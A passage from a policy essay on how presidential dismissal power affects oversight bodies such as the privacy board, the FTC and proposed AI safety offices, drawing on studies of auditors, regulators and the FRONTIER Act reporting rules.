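The law that created the board doesn't expressly restrict dismissal, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred a restriction from the board's purpose. Without one, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered the board to take both men back. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. Its judges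 thought that Congress can limit the president's power only by doing so clearly, and that it had not done so here.

The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. On 13 November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. The appeals court had still not ruled, more than 21 months after they lost their posts. That month, its judges were also considering removals at two little-known boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

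The privacy board's case could matter for AI because the board only investigates, publishes and advises, and *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect the members of such a body from dismissal. But the judges may never reach that question, because they could rule against LeBlanc and Felten on the ground that the statute contains no for-cause rule. The drafters of an AI bill would then learn little from the case.

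Even a quick victory would have given the board a quorum only until January 2026 at the latest, when Felten would have had to leave. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and the other remaining member would have been one short of a quorum until the president nominated and the Senate confirmed another member.

### What the one-member board published

After the board lost its quorum, its staff could still produce reports under rules it had adopted in October 2024 in case it fell below three members. On 2 April 2026 it released a long staff report on Section 702, a surveillance law that would lapse that month unless Congress renewed it. The law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The messages of Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same databases.

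PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists Williams as the only board member. According to the board's *Events and Press* page, the staff concluded that the programme remained one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats and that reforms since 2023 had improved privacy. Williams also published an opinion article urging Congress to renew the law.

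The board had taken a different position in 2023, when its majority of three Democrats recommended requiring court approval for the government to search the collected data for information about Americans. Williams and the other Republican dissented. By 2026 Trump had dismissed all three Democrats, and one of the dissenters was the only member left.

In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, told Americans not to "fall for" the new report. A board spokesperson replied that professional staff had written it under the 2024 rules. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, praised the report as timely and described it as making a strong case for renewal.

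The conclusions might have changed anyway, because Congress amended the law in 2024 and the FBI now runs far fewer searches for Americans' information. A full board might also have become less critical. There is also no sign that Williams wrote, or told her staff to write, anything she didn't believe, since her view in 2026 matched her dissent in 2023.

The case is more worrying in one respect, because Trump did not have to pressure anyone. He dismissed the members who disagreed, which left the board's name, staff and access to secret files with the one member who already thought well of the programme. In 2023 a senator could compare the majority's argument with the dissent, but in 2026 the board had no other member with the same access who could publish a disagreement.

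### The FTC's statement on AI accuracy

When Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, the commission could keep operating because it counts its quorum from the members in office. The difference in quorum rules largely explains why the privacy board lost the power to vote, while the FTC continued with all its powers but without the members most likely to vote no.

On 1 July 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission would apply the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices to AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, and away from what users asked for or would reasonably expect.

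The commission also suggested that federal law may override some state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's, which it said appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims (FTC, 2026). *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the proposal closely follows Trump's AI Action Plan and his order against "woke AI" in government.

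*Slaughter* did not produce the statement, though the dates might suggest it did. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the FTC in December 2025, in Executive Order 14365, to issue one within 90 days. The commission missed the March deadline by more than three months. The 2025 dismissals are a more plausible cause, since they had already removed anyone likely to write a dissent.

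Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) noted that the commission's earlier AI work had mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The commission has also reversed at least one decision. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025 it cancelled the resulting order, citing the AI Action Plan.

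Here too, the people in charge had apparently not changed their minds. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the Rytr case in 2024, when he was in the minority under a Democratic president. He may have written the 2026 proposal because Trump told him to, because he agreed with it, or both. Outsiders have no good way to tell, because the document would be the same in each case.

Groups that often disagree about regulation criticised the proposal. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, argued that it would make the government a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in breach of the First Amendment. It also warned that the statement's vagueness and its origin in the White House would allow "jawboning", in which officials informally press companies to do what the law doesn't require. The market-oriented International Center for Law & Economics thought the passage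 on state laws was so brief that it might mislead companies and courts. TechFreedom (2026) had argued in March, before the proposal came out, that the relevant section of the FTC Act does not by its own terms override any state law.

Comments closed on 31 July, and the commission had apparently not issued a final statement by early December. Even the draft could affect how developers write to the government. A company that reports an agency's misuse of its model may have to explain how it trained the model to refuse certain requests. An FTC chairman who wanted to please the president could read that explanation as an admission of undisclosed steering.

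The FTC still gathers facts about AI. In September 2025, when all its commissioners were Republicans, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Losing its minority members therefore did not make the commission idle or uniformly friendly to industry. But the White House had no reason to dislike an inquiry into children's safety, so the inquiry is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a report that embarrassed the president.

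### Looking for officials who censor themselves

There is good evidence that dismissals can disable a body and can change its conclusions by changing who decides. None of the four cases provides direct evidence of self-censorship. No statistician, auditor or lawyer from these bodies has publicly described dropping a finding out of fear. Two of the cases suggest the opposite, since the labour bureau soon published worse figures and Stebbins criticised Hegseth.

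Both of those examples come from work that officials couldn't easily leave undone. Self-censorship is more likely where officials choose what to look at. Inspectors general start many audits on their own initiative, and readers wouldn't notice if one never began. The same is true when a board's staff decide which secret programme to review next. Counting published reports wouldn't reveal much, because an office could replace a study of the secretary's contracts with one of late travel claims without publishing fewer reports.

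One could instead compare the subjects that inspectors chose before and after January 2025. The inspectors Trump kept, including Michael Horowitz at the Justice Department and Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security, are a possible comparison group. But he chose whom to keep, perhaps because he expected less trouble from them, and they had seen him dismiss 17 others. If they also became more cautious, their offices would change in the same direction as those of the dismissed inspectors, and comparing the two groups would show no effect.

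## Statistical studies and field experiments on oversight bodies

The dismissals of 2025 had no comparison group, but some studies of political control have had one. Some scored dozens of regulators, some sent the same request to more than a hundred agencies, and others used a lottery that decided which Brazilian mayors were audited. None ran the ideal experiment, which would randomly protect some agency heads from dismissal and not others. Their results apply to AI reports only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much better than others.

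### Does protection in law produce independence in practice?

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, compared 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in fields from competition and energy to food safety. They used each regulator's statute to score its legal independence on items such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, and who controls the budget and the staff.

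Independence in practice was harder to score, because ministers' private pressure on regulators goes unrecorded. Hanretty and Koop instead used the careers of 321 chief executives, calculating how often a change of government led to a new chief executive within six months and how quickly chief executives turned over in general. The Greek financial markets regulator, for example, went through five changes of government and got a new chief after only one of them, in 2004, but that time the incoming government replaced the whole board. The regulator also had a high turnover of chiefs, so it scored low.

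Legal independence predicted independence in practice, but only modestly. An agency one standard deviation higher on the legal index scored about 0.2 higher on the practical one, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The strength of a country's rule of law had about twice that effect. Regulators also scored higher where more political actors had to agree before anyone could punish them. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for the Greek regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample. They were still optimistic, because a parliament can rewrite a statute much more easily than it can improve a country's respect for law.

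The result is fragile. The plain correlation between the two scores is close to zero (0.03), and the link appears only after adjusting for the rule of law and the other factors. It also weakens when the window after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six, narrowly missing even the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Hanretty and Koop cite other researchers who found no link. A review chapter, *The independence of regulatory authorities*, takes the middle position that statutes shape regulators' autonomy without fully determining it.

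For AI reports, the bigger difficulty is using turnover as the measure. A chief executive who gives every minister what he wants will keep the job for years and look very independent. The formal models predict this problem with counting dismissals. Hanretty and Koop knew about it and looked at the 26 chief executives who had served 12 years or more. They argued that 18 of these were unlikely to have been subservient, because their agencies had never changed chiefs after a change of government, but an obliging chief would also survive every change. The biographies they give are better evidence. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving chief, ran Sweden's environmental agency and successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river.

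The careers also show that governments rarely dismissed regulators they disliked. Far more often, they waited for the term to end and chose someone else. Britain's Labour government did this in 2000 with the head of the Office of Fair Trading. According to a press report that Hanretty and Koop quote, some observers thought his real offence was refusing "politically inspired demands for inquiries". A rule that allows dismissal only for cause doesn't protect an official whose term is not renewed.

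All 87 agencies in Hanretty and Koop's sample were already outside the ministerial hierarchy, so CAISI, the UK AISI and the EU's AI Office would not have qualified. The study therefore offers some evidence on how fairly independent regulators differ from very independent ones, but none on how either differs from a unit inside a ministry. With AI, most governments are choosing between an independent regulator and a ministry unit.

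### The same request to 132 agencies

Wood and Lewis (2017), in *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, measured something closer to disclosure. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and normally gives the agency 20 working days to decide. On 9 May 2011, Wood and Lewis had private citizens send two requests to each of 132 agencies. The first was a routine request for the agency's log of the previous year's requests. The second was a more sensitive request for a list of the requests that a political appointee had reviewed or helped decide.

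Wood and Lewis then waited a year, during which agencies filled 195 of the 264 requests. Counting each unanswered request as a full year, the average wait was 122 days. After adjusting for size and workload, they estimated that agencies in the Executive Office of the President, which are the closest to the White House, took about 34 days longer than independent commissions.

Wood and Lewis found little sign that appointees caused the delay by holding up awkward answers. Every type of agency was somewhat slower with the delicate request, by about nine days on average, but the agencies closest to politicians were not especially slow with it. They were also no more likely to withhold material or send a poor answer. Wood and Lewis concluded that political control probably leads to worse management, or draws good staff away from dull procedural work.

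This counts only weakly against the idea that political control mainly works by suppression. Wood and Lewis say the delicate request may not have been delicate enough to alarm anyone. Of the 87 replies they analysed for that request, 69 said that no such records existed. They had no way to judge the quality of those replies, because an agency that preferred not to look would have sent the same letter as one that had found nothing.

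Only five agencies belonged to the Executive Office, so the 34-day figure rests on ten requests. Agencies also differ in many ways besides their distance from the president. Wood and Lewis found no clear effect when they used a different index, which measured how far the law insulates an agency's decision-makers. That null result may be more relevant to protection from dismissal than the headline result.

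By chance, Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee under a Democratic president, had already asked 107 agencies for the same logs, covering more years, in January 2011. They answered him in 29 days on average, while the citizens waited an average of 96 days for the routine request. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because the longest wait recorded for Issa was 95 days and the citizens' could run to a year. Still, agencies that had already compiled the documents for Issa took longer to send a smaller set to a member of the public. Who asked seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of agency. An opposition chairman with influence over budgets could get routine records even from departments whose heads the president could dismiss.

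However, he knew what to ask for, because every agency is known to keep a log of requests. A legislator can't request a developer's report without knowing that it exists.

### Growth figures and satellite pictures

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) is one of the few studies here that deal with national leaders. Governments like to report strong growth, and satellite images offer a way to check, because towns and roads get brighter at night as an economy grows and governments can't alter the images. Martinez measured how much reported output rises when a country's lights brighten by a given amount, and compared democracies with autocracies. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, which has the same title.

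The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7%. The gap remained after he adjusted for many economic differences that might explain it, such as autocracies having more output in places that satellites can't see. It was also larger where a government had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which is hard to explain by economic structure.

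For AI reporting, the most useful finding is which figures autocratic governments exaggerate. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said that these governments avoid inflating numbers that others can verify, such as foreign trade, which the partner country also records. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which nobody else records. If that holds more widely, political leaders will distort a finding less when an outsider can measure the same thing. They would then be more likely to distort findings about a version of a model adapted for a security agency than findings about a model that anyone can buy and test.

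Martinez compared whole political systems, so his study can't establish whether an independent statistics office would solve the problem. Autocracies and democracies differ in their courts, newspapers and opposition parties, as well as in how they treat statisticians. The night-time lights data also don't identify who exaggerates the figures. It could be a statistician acting out of fear or obedience, or a provincial governor who sends inflated numbers to an honest office in the capital. Democracies are his baseline, so the 35% estimate doesn't measure how a democratic president would treat an incident report.

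### Brazil's lottery for mayors

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It held the draws in public, alongside the national lottery, and invited the press and political parties to watch. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each town examining accounts, inspecting building sites and hearing complaints. Their report went to prosecutors, a separate federal audit court and the town's own legislature, and a summary went online and to the media.

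*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) used the lottery as a natural experiment, since chance determined whether a town's report came out before or after the municipal elections of October 2004. The study compared 205 first-term mayors whose voters could have read the findings before voting with 168 whose voters could not. Auditors visited both groups, so Ferraz and Finan could measure corruption the same way in each and compare mayors with equally bad records.

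On average, the audits made no clear difference to re-election. Mayors audited before the vote were re-elected at a rate 3.6 percentage points lower, a gap well within the range of chance. Reports of corruption hurt mayors, but a clean report could help one whom voters had assumed to be corrupt, and the average combines the two effects. In the preferred estimate, publishing a report that listed two corrupt violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 40%, and one that listed three cut it by almost 14.

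When auditors found three violations, publishing the results before the election lowered the mayor's chance of reelection by about 16 percentage points in towns with one local radio station and by about 4 points in towns without one. A clean report raised a mayor's chance by 17 points in towns with a station. All the audit summaries were online, but only about a quarter of the towns had a station.

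The 7-point estimate excludes 11 towns with more than five violations and is significant only at the 10% level. Including those towns roughly halves the effect, which could then be due to chance. Radio stations were also not randomly assigned, so towns with one may have differed in other ways, though Ferraz and Finan got similar results after controlling for income, literacy and several other characteristics.

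The 2004 comparison doesn't fully settle whether the audits worked only because people could read them, since all the reports eventually became public. It shows that voters can't punish what they learn about too late. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) examines what happened after the audits. The lottery could select a town more than once, so the study compares towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit.

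J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* covers a sample of 1,949 municipalities. An audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against the municipality's officials 20% more likely.

The published version, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), attributes most of the reduction to consequences other than losing votes, which suggests that mayors feared prosecutors more than voters. That conclusion depends on a mathematical model of how mayors weigh the risks, because the lottery alone couldn't establish it. If it is right, a report can restrain an official without much public attention, provided it reaches a prosecutor the official doesn't control. Brazilian mayors meet that condition because they don't control federal prosecutors, but it may not hold for an American president, who can dismiss the attorney general.

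### An auditor inside the president's own government

The auditors worked for the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), a part of Brazil's federal executive headed by a minister whom the president can dismiss at will. The CGU would hardly count as independent on Hanretty and Koop's index, yet it exposed hundreds of elected politicians, published its findings, and continued to do both. This is good evidence that an oversight body can check politicians without protection from dismissal.

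However, these politicians were mayors, who had no power over the CGU's staff or budget, and the president had little to lose if a small-town mayor was found to be corrupt. The auditors also had some security, since they were well-paid career officials hired through competitive examinations.

Mayors allied with the president are the most useful group for testing favouritism, because he had something to lose from their audits. Ferraz and Finan looked for favouritism and found none, but only about 15 of their 373 mayors belonged to President Lula's Workers' Party, so their estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.86 violations, about half of what auditors found in an average town, so quite a lot of favouritism could have gone unnoticed. The lottery probably did more than anyone's good intentions to keep the process fair, since a minister couldn't choose which towns the auditors would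 visit.

Ferraz and Finan also mention a 2007 study by Benjamin Olken, based on an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages. He found that central government audits did more to control corruption in building projects than encouraging villagers to help monitor them. There too, a higher level of government was checking a lower one.

In partial contrast, Puerto Rico's constitution gives the comptroller, who audits the municipalities, a ten-year term that only impeachment can end early. The comptroller's office audits towns in rotation, so some audits happen to come out shortly before an election and others long before. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) used this timing in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* and found considerably less corruption in towns where an audit was due out before the vote. Mayors of those towns were also re-elected more often. By the next round of audits the difference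 in corruption had disappeared, so mayors had behaved well only while voters were about to see the results.

A strongly protected auditor and an unprotected one both had some effect on mayors. These two studies can't establish whether protection makes a difference, because they measured different things in very different places and neither compared a protected auditor with an unprotected one.

Later research suggests that publishing findings influences voters less than the Brazilian elections indicated. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning et al., 2019) reports seven coordinated randomised trials in six countries, in which voters received information about their politicians' performance. The researchers agreed in advance how to combine the results, which guards against selective reporting. Overall, they found no evidence that the campaigns changed how people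 voted. This doesn't refute Ferraz and Finan, because leaflets from researchers differ from an official audit reported on local radio, but it does show that people won't necessarily act on a published finding.

### Giving politicians more oversight in Uganda

If officials are lazy or corrupt, shielding them from politicians could make things worse. Raffler (2022), in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, tested whether strengthening politicians' oversight would help in 260 local governments in Uganda. Elected councillors there are supposed to supervise the officials who run local services, but many know little about their powers or where the money goes. In randomly selected places, councillors received training and detailed budget information.

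The councillors monitored officials more closely, but public services improved mainly where the ruling party was less dominant in local politics. Where it dominated, politicians and senior officials were often on the same side, so better-informed councillors had less reason to challenge the officials.

This gives conditional support to the argument for political control, which is that somebody should be able to call officials to account. Supervision by politicians seems to help when they don't share the interests of the people they supervise. A minister may well meet that condition when supervising an office that tests a private company's models, but doesn't when the office has just received a complaint about his own ministry.

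### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Only one of these experiments changed how much the auditors depended on the firms they audited. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must commission a yearly pollution audit from a private firm and send it to the state regulator. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 473 factories. For those factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers re-measured some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

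Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their emissions, apparently because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

The Gujarat study is the best experimental evidence that people report falsely when the subject of the report controls their livelihood. Unusually, the researchers could also tell which reports were false, because engineers had gone back and measured the same chimneys. Wood and Lewis couldn't tell an honest "no records" response from a dishonest one.

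One limitation of the experiment is that Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the new source of pay and how much from auditors knowing their work might be checked. Paying auditors from a central fund without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Another limitation is that the auditors gained independence from factories, not from politicians, and the regulator that now paid them was part of the state government.

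### What carries over to national leaders and frontier AI

The table shows what varied in each of the five experiments and natural experiments, and the overseer's relationship to the people it was checking.

| Study | Who was checked | Power over the overseer | Did publication vary? | Did independence vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and Finan | Brazilian mayors | None; the auditor belonged to the federal executive | Yes, before or after an election | No |
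| Avis and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | None; the same auditor | No | No |
| Bobonis and colleagues | Puerto Rican mayors | None; the auditor had a ten-year term | Yes, the timing | No |
| Raffler | Ugandan local officials | Little formally; often in the same party | No | No; politicians got more oversight |
| Duflo and colleagues | Gujarati factories | Before the change, they chose and paid the auditor | No | Yes, from the factories |

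None of the five experiments tested the hardest case, in which an auditor reports on a politician who could dismiss him. CAISI's head is in that position when reporting on the Commerce Department, as is the UK AISI when reporting on its own ministry. The closest comparison is Gujarat, where a factory could drop its auditor much as a minister can drop an official. The motives seem comparable, but an official has a career, a professional reputation and colleagues who may talk, all of which could make her braver than a small firm that needs the fee.

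The evidence applies best to reports about companies. A developer that picks and pays the outside firm that tests its model is in much the same position as the Gujarati factories, so the results would probably be similar in at least some cases. Governments could use much the same remedy by assigning the testers and repeating some of the tests.

The Brazilian results carry over reasonably well to lower levels of government. If a city's police force used a model to draw up lists of activists, an office under the president could probably investigate and publish its findings, as the CGU did with mayors, except perhaps when the president's own allies were involved. The results are much weaker evidence about how such an office would treat a president or prime minister. Two other studies do cover national politicians: Martinez, who compared whole political systems, and, less directly, Hanretty and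 Koop, who used data on careers. Neither looked at whether a particular official disclosed a particular fact.

AI is also harder for the public to understand than municipal accounts. Ferraz and Finan describe a contractor in the town of São Francisco do Conde that charged 5 million reais for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work, and it gave the mayor's family an apartment. Radio listeners could easily understand that story. A finding that a model invents grounds for suspicion in some fraction of cases takes much more explaining, and officials can argue for months over whether the test was realistic. The CGU's teams could also go to the town hall and inspect the accounts themselves, whereas a body that receives AI reports mostly depends on what the developer chooses to write.

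Brazil has about 5,500 municipalities, so auditors could visit a random few each month without the others knowing which would be next. With only a handful of frontier developers and one national government to examine, a lottery would soon become predictable, although an office could still choose at random which models or government uses to examine.

The 34 days, the 7 points, the 8% and the 35% are specific to their settings and should not be used in an estimate for AI. Gujarat's repeat measurements and Martinez's trade figures both suggest that outside measurement restrains false reporting. An independent laboratory can measure a model on public sale whether or not anyone protects the official who received the report, but it would need somebody inside the government to give it access to a model running on a classified network.

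## Designs that do not rely on a protected official

After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the heads of most federal offices that regulate companies from removal at will by the president. It can still decide who else receives a copy of a report, when part of it must become public, and how the law treats an engineer who discloses information. The main House bills of 2026 put an appointee of the Commerce Secretary in charge, so any check they offer on a president has to come from rules like these.

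### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would restore a federal duty to report. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to summarise the risks of their internal models, normally every three months.

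The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, and the president can dismiss the Secretary at will. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. It attributes the difference to drafting, because an earlier version gave the work to CAISI's director. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that determine who must report, but not lower them. An administration could therefore exempt some developers without asking Congress, but only through a public rulemaking.

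The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does an unauthorised change to its weights. If someone secretly altered a model to make it loyal to one politician, a developer that found out would have to report it. But like the state laws, the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer may also delay publishing its report on a model it supplies under a national security secrecy agreement, as long as the Under Secretary gets a copy.

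The best protection against a president is an option for state attorneys general to sign up to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries. Voters elect most of them and the president can't dismiss them, so each would decide separately what to do. Extra recipients helped most under that condition in the earlier calculation. However, the Under Secretary could obstruct them by delaying or never writing the sign-up regulations, which the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. State attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the reporting rules, but a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would put theirs on hold. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a cooperative developer could file its own case and pursue it slowly.

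States would also lose the power to set their own rules for developers on incident reports, safety disclosures and audits for catastrophic risk. That would probably end the reports to the offices in California and New York, which answer to governors. Reports would then go to one recipient who answers to the president and to any attorneys general who managed to sign up.

Congress would learn much more about the government's actions against developers than about developers' reports. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to send the order and the reasons for it to four congressional committees within three days. Nobody else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. A rule like this might have forced the Commerce Department to explain to Congress why it made Anthropic withdraw Mythos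 and Fable, unless officials had based the order on a different ground. Congress would get one anonymous summary a year of the incidents that developers report, starting in 2028.

### Other bills, and the November elections

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would put CAISI into law without creating a general duty to report. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress allowed for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint a director with suitable experience.

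A statute would mainly make CAISI harder to reorganise or abolish. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, had no statute of its own. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were looking into a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Even if CAISI had a statute, the Secretary of Commerce could leave the director's post empty or hold back a finding.

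Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from a much longer discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft, like the Act, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, who would analyse reports from private auditors. The sponsors left the draft's section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation out of the FRONTIER Act.

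Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter scheme in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to join a testing programme at the Energy Department before deploying an advanced model, and to hand over whatever the department asked for, including the model's weights. The president can dismiss the Energy Secretary at will. Congress would mainly receive the Secretary's recommendations for permanent oversight.

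As of early September 2026, the House had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act since referring it to two committees (LegiScan 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote that month, with new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes, lapses and must be reintroduced.

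Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Attaching AI provisions to bills that must pass every year may be more realistic than overriding a veto. Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police developers, but since *Slaughter* the president could dismiss its leaders.

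Congress can take some actions without the president's signature. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend. The companies could have ignored that request because it came from the minority, but from January the same legislators will be able to issue subpoenas. A House committee could also open a channel for developers' reports under its own rules. It is unclear whether one committee will take charge. Lau and colleagues reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and that several future committee chairs were trying to stop one because it could take some of their work.

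### What each device protects

The table compares seven ways of making reports count when the president can dismiss the head of the receiving body.

| Device | Step it protects | Lever it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Acted on | Dismissal, followed by an acting head | Speed: the post may stay empty for months |
| Supermajority vote needed to withhold a report | Disclosed | Instruction to the staff who would send it | Secrecy: dangerous details may get out by default |
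| Developers file with committee leaders of both parties | Disclosed | None over the recipients, but the government can punish the developer | Secrecy: more people can leak |
| Recipient in the legislative branch | Understood and disclosed | Appointment and budget | Speed: it cannot order anyone to stop |
| Automatic publication dates | Disclosed | Control of publication, through exceptions | Secrecy: attackers read the reports too |
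| Protection for staff who disclose | Filed candidly and disclosed | Appointment of those who enforce the protection | Accountability: one employee decides |
| Licensed private auditors | Filed candidly and understood | Instruction, through the threat to a licence | Accountability: nobody elected chooses them |

**Senate confirmation** makes it harder to install someone who will bury reports. It offers little protection after that, because a president can dismiss the official and rely on an acting head, who may generally serve for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. Confirmation is also slow, and the Senate took about seven months to confirm Raman at NIST.

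**Quorum rules** can make dismissals more damaging. The privacy board lost its power to vote when it lost three members. Congress could avoid this by requiring a board to release each report unless its members vote to withhold it. Suppose a board has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and must send each report to Congress after 60 days unless four members vote to withhold it. If the president dismisses two members, the remaining three cannot block the release. The president could still appoint nominal independents who agree with him, or order the staff not to send the report. The Justice Department argued in 1982 that Congress cannot make an executive agency report to it directly without giving the president's staff a chance to review the report. A court that agreed might strike down the rule.

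**Filing with Congress** avoids that objection if the developer sends the report directly, because a private company is not part of the executive branch. Lobbyists already register with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate under a 1995 law, and those two officers refer suspected violations to a federal prosecutor. An AI statute could require developers to send identical copies to the chair and the senior minority member of one committee in each chamber. The minority members' copies would matter most when the president's party controlled Congress.

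Members of Congress also have stronger protection than any commissioner ever had. A president can't dismiss them or prosecute them for what they read out in a committee hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected him from prosecution for it.

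The drawback is that this gives a developer's secrets to people who may gain from using them. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, quote Jeffries promising a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and of Lutnick's Commerce Department. A company that has made an embarrassing mistake may write less candidly if it expects a televised hearing. It would make sense to send reports about companies to a technical agency and reports about the government to Congress. Some incidents would involve both, so developers would have some room to choose the route that suited them.

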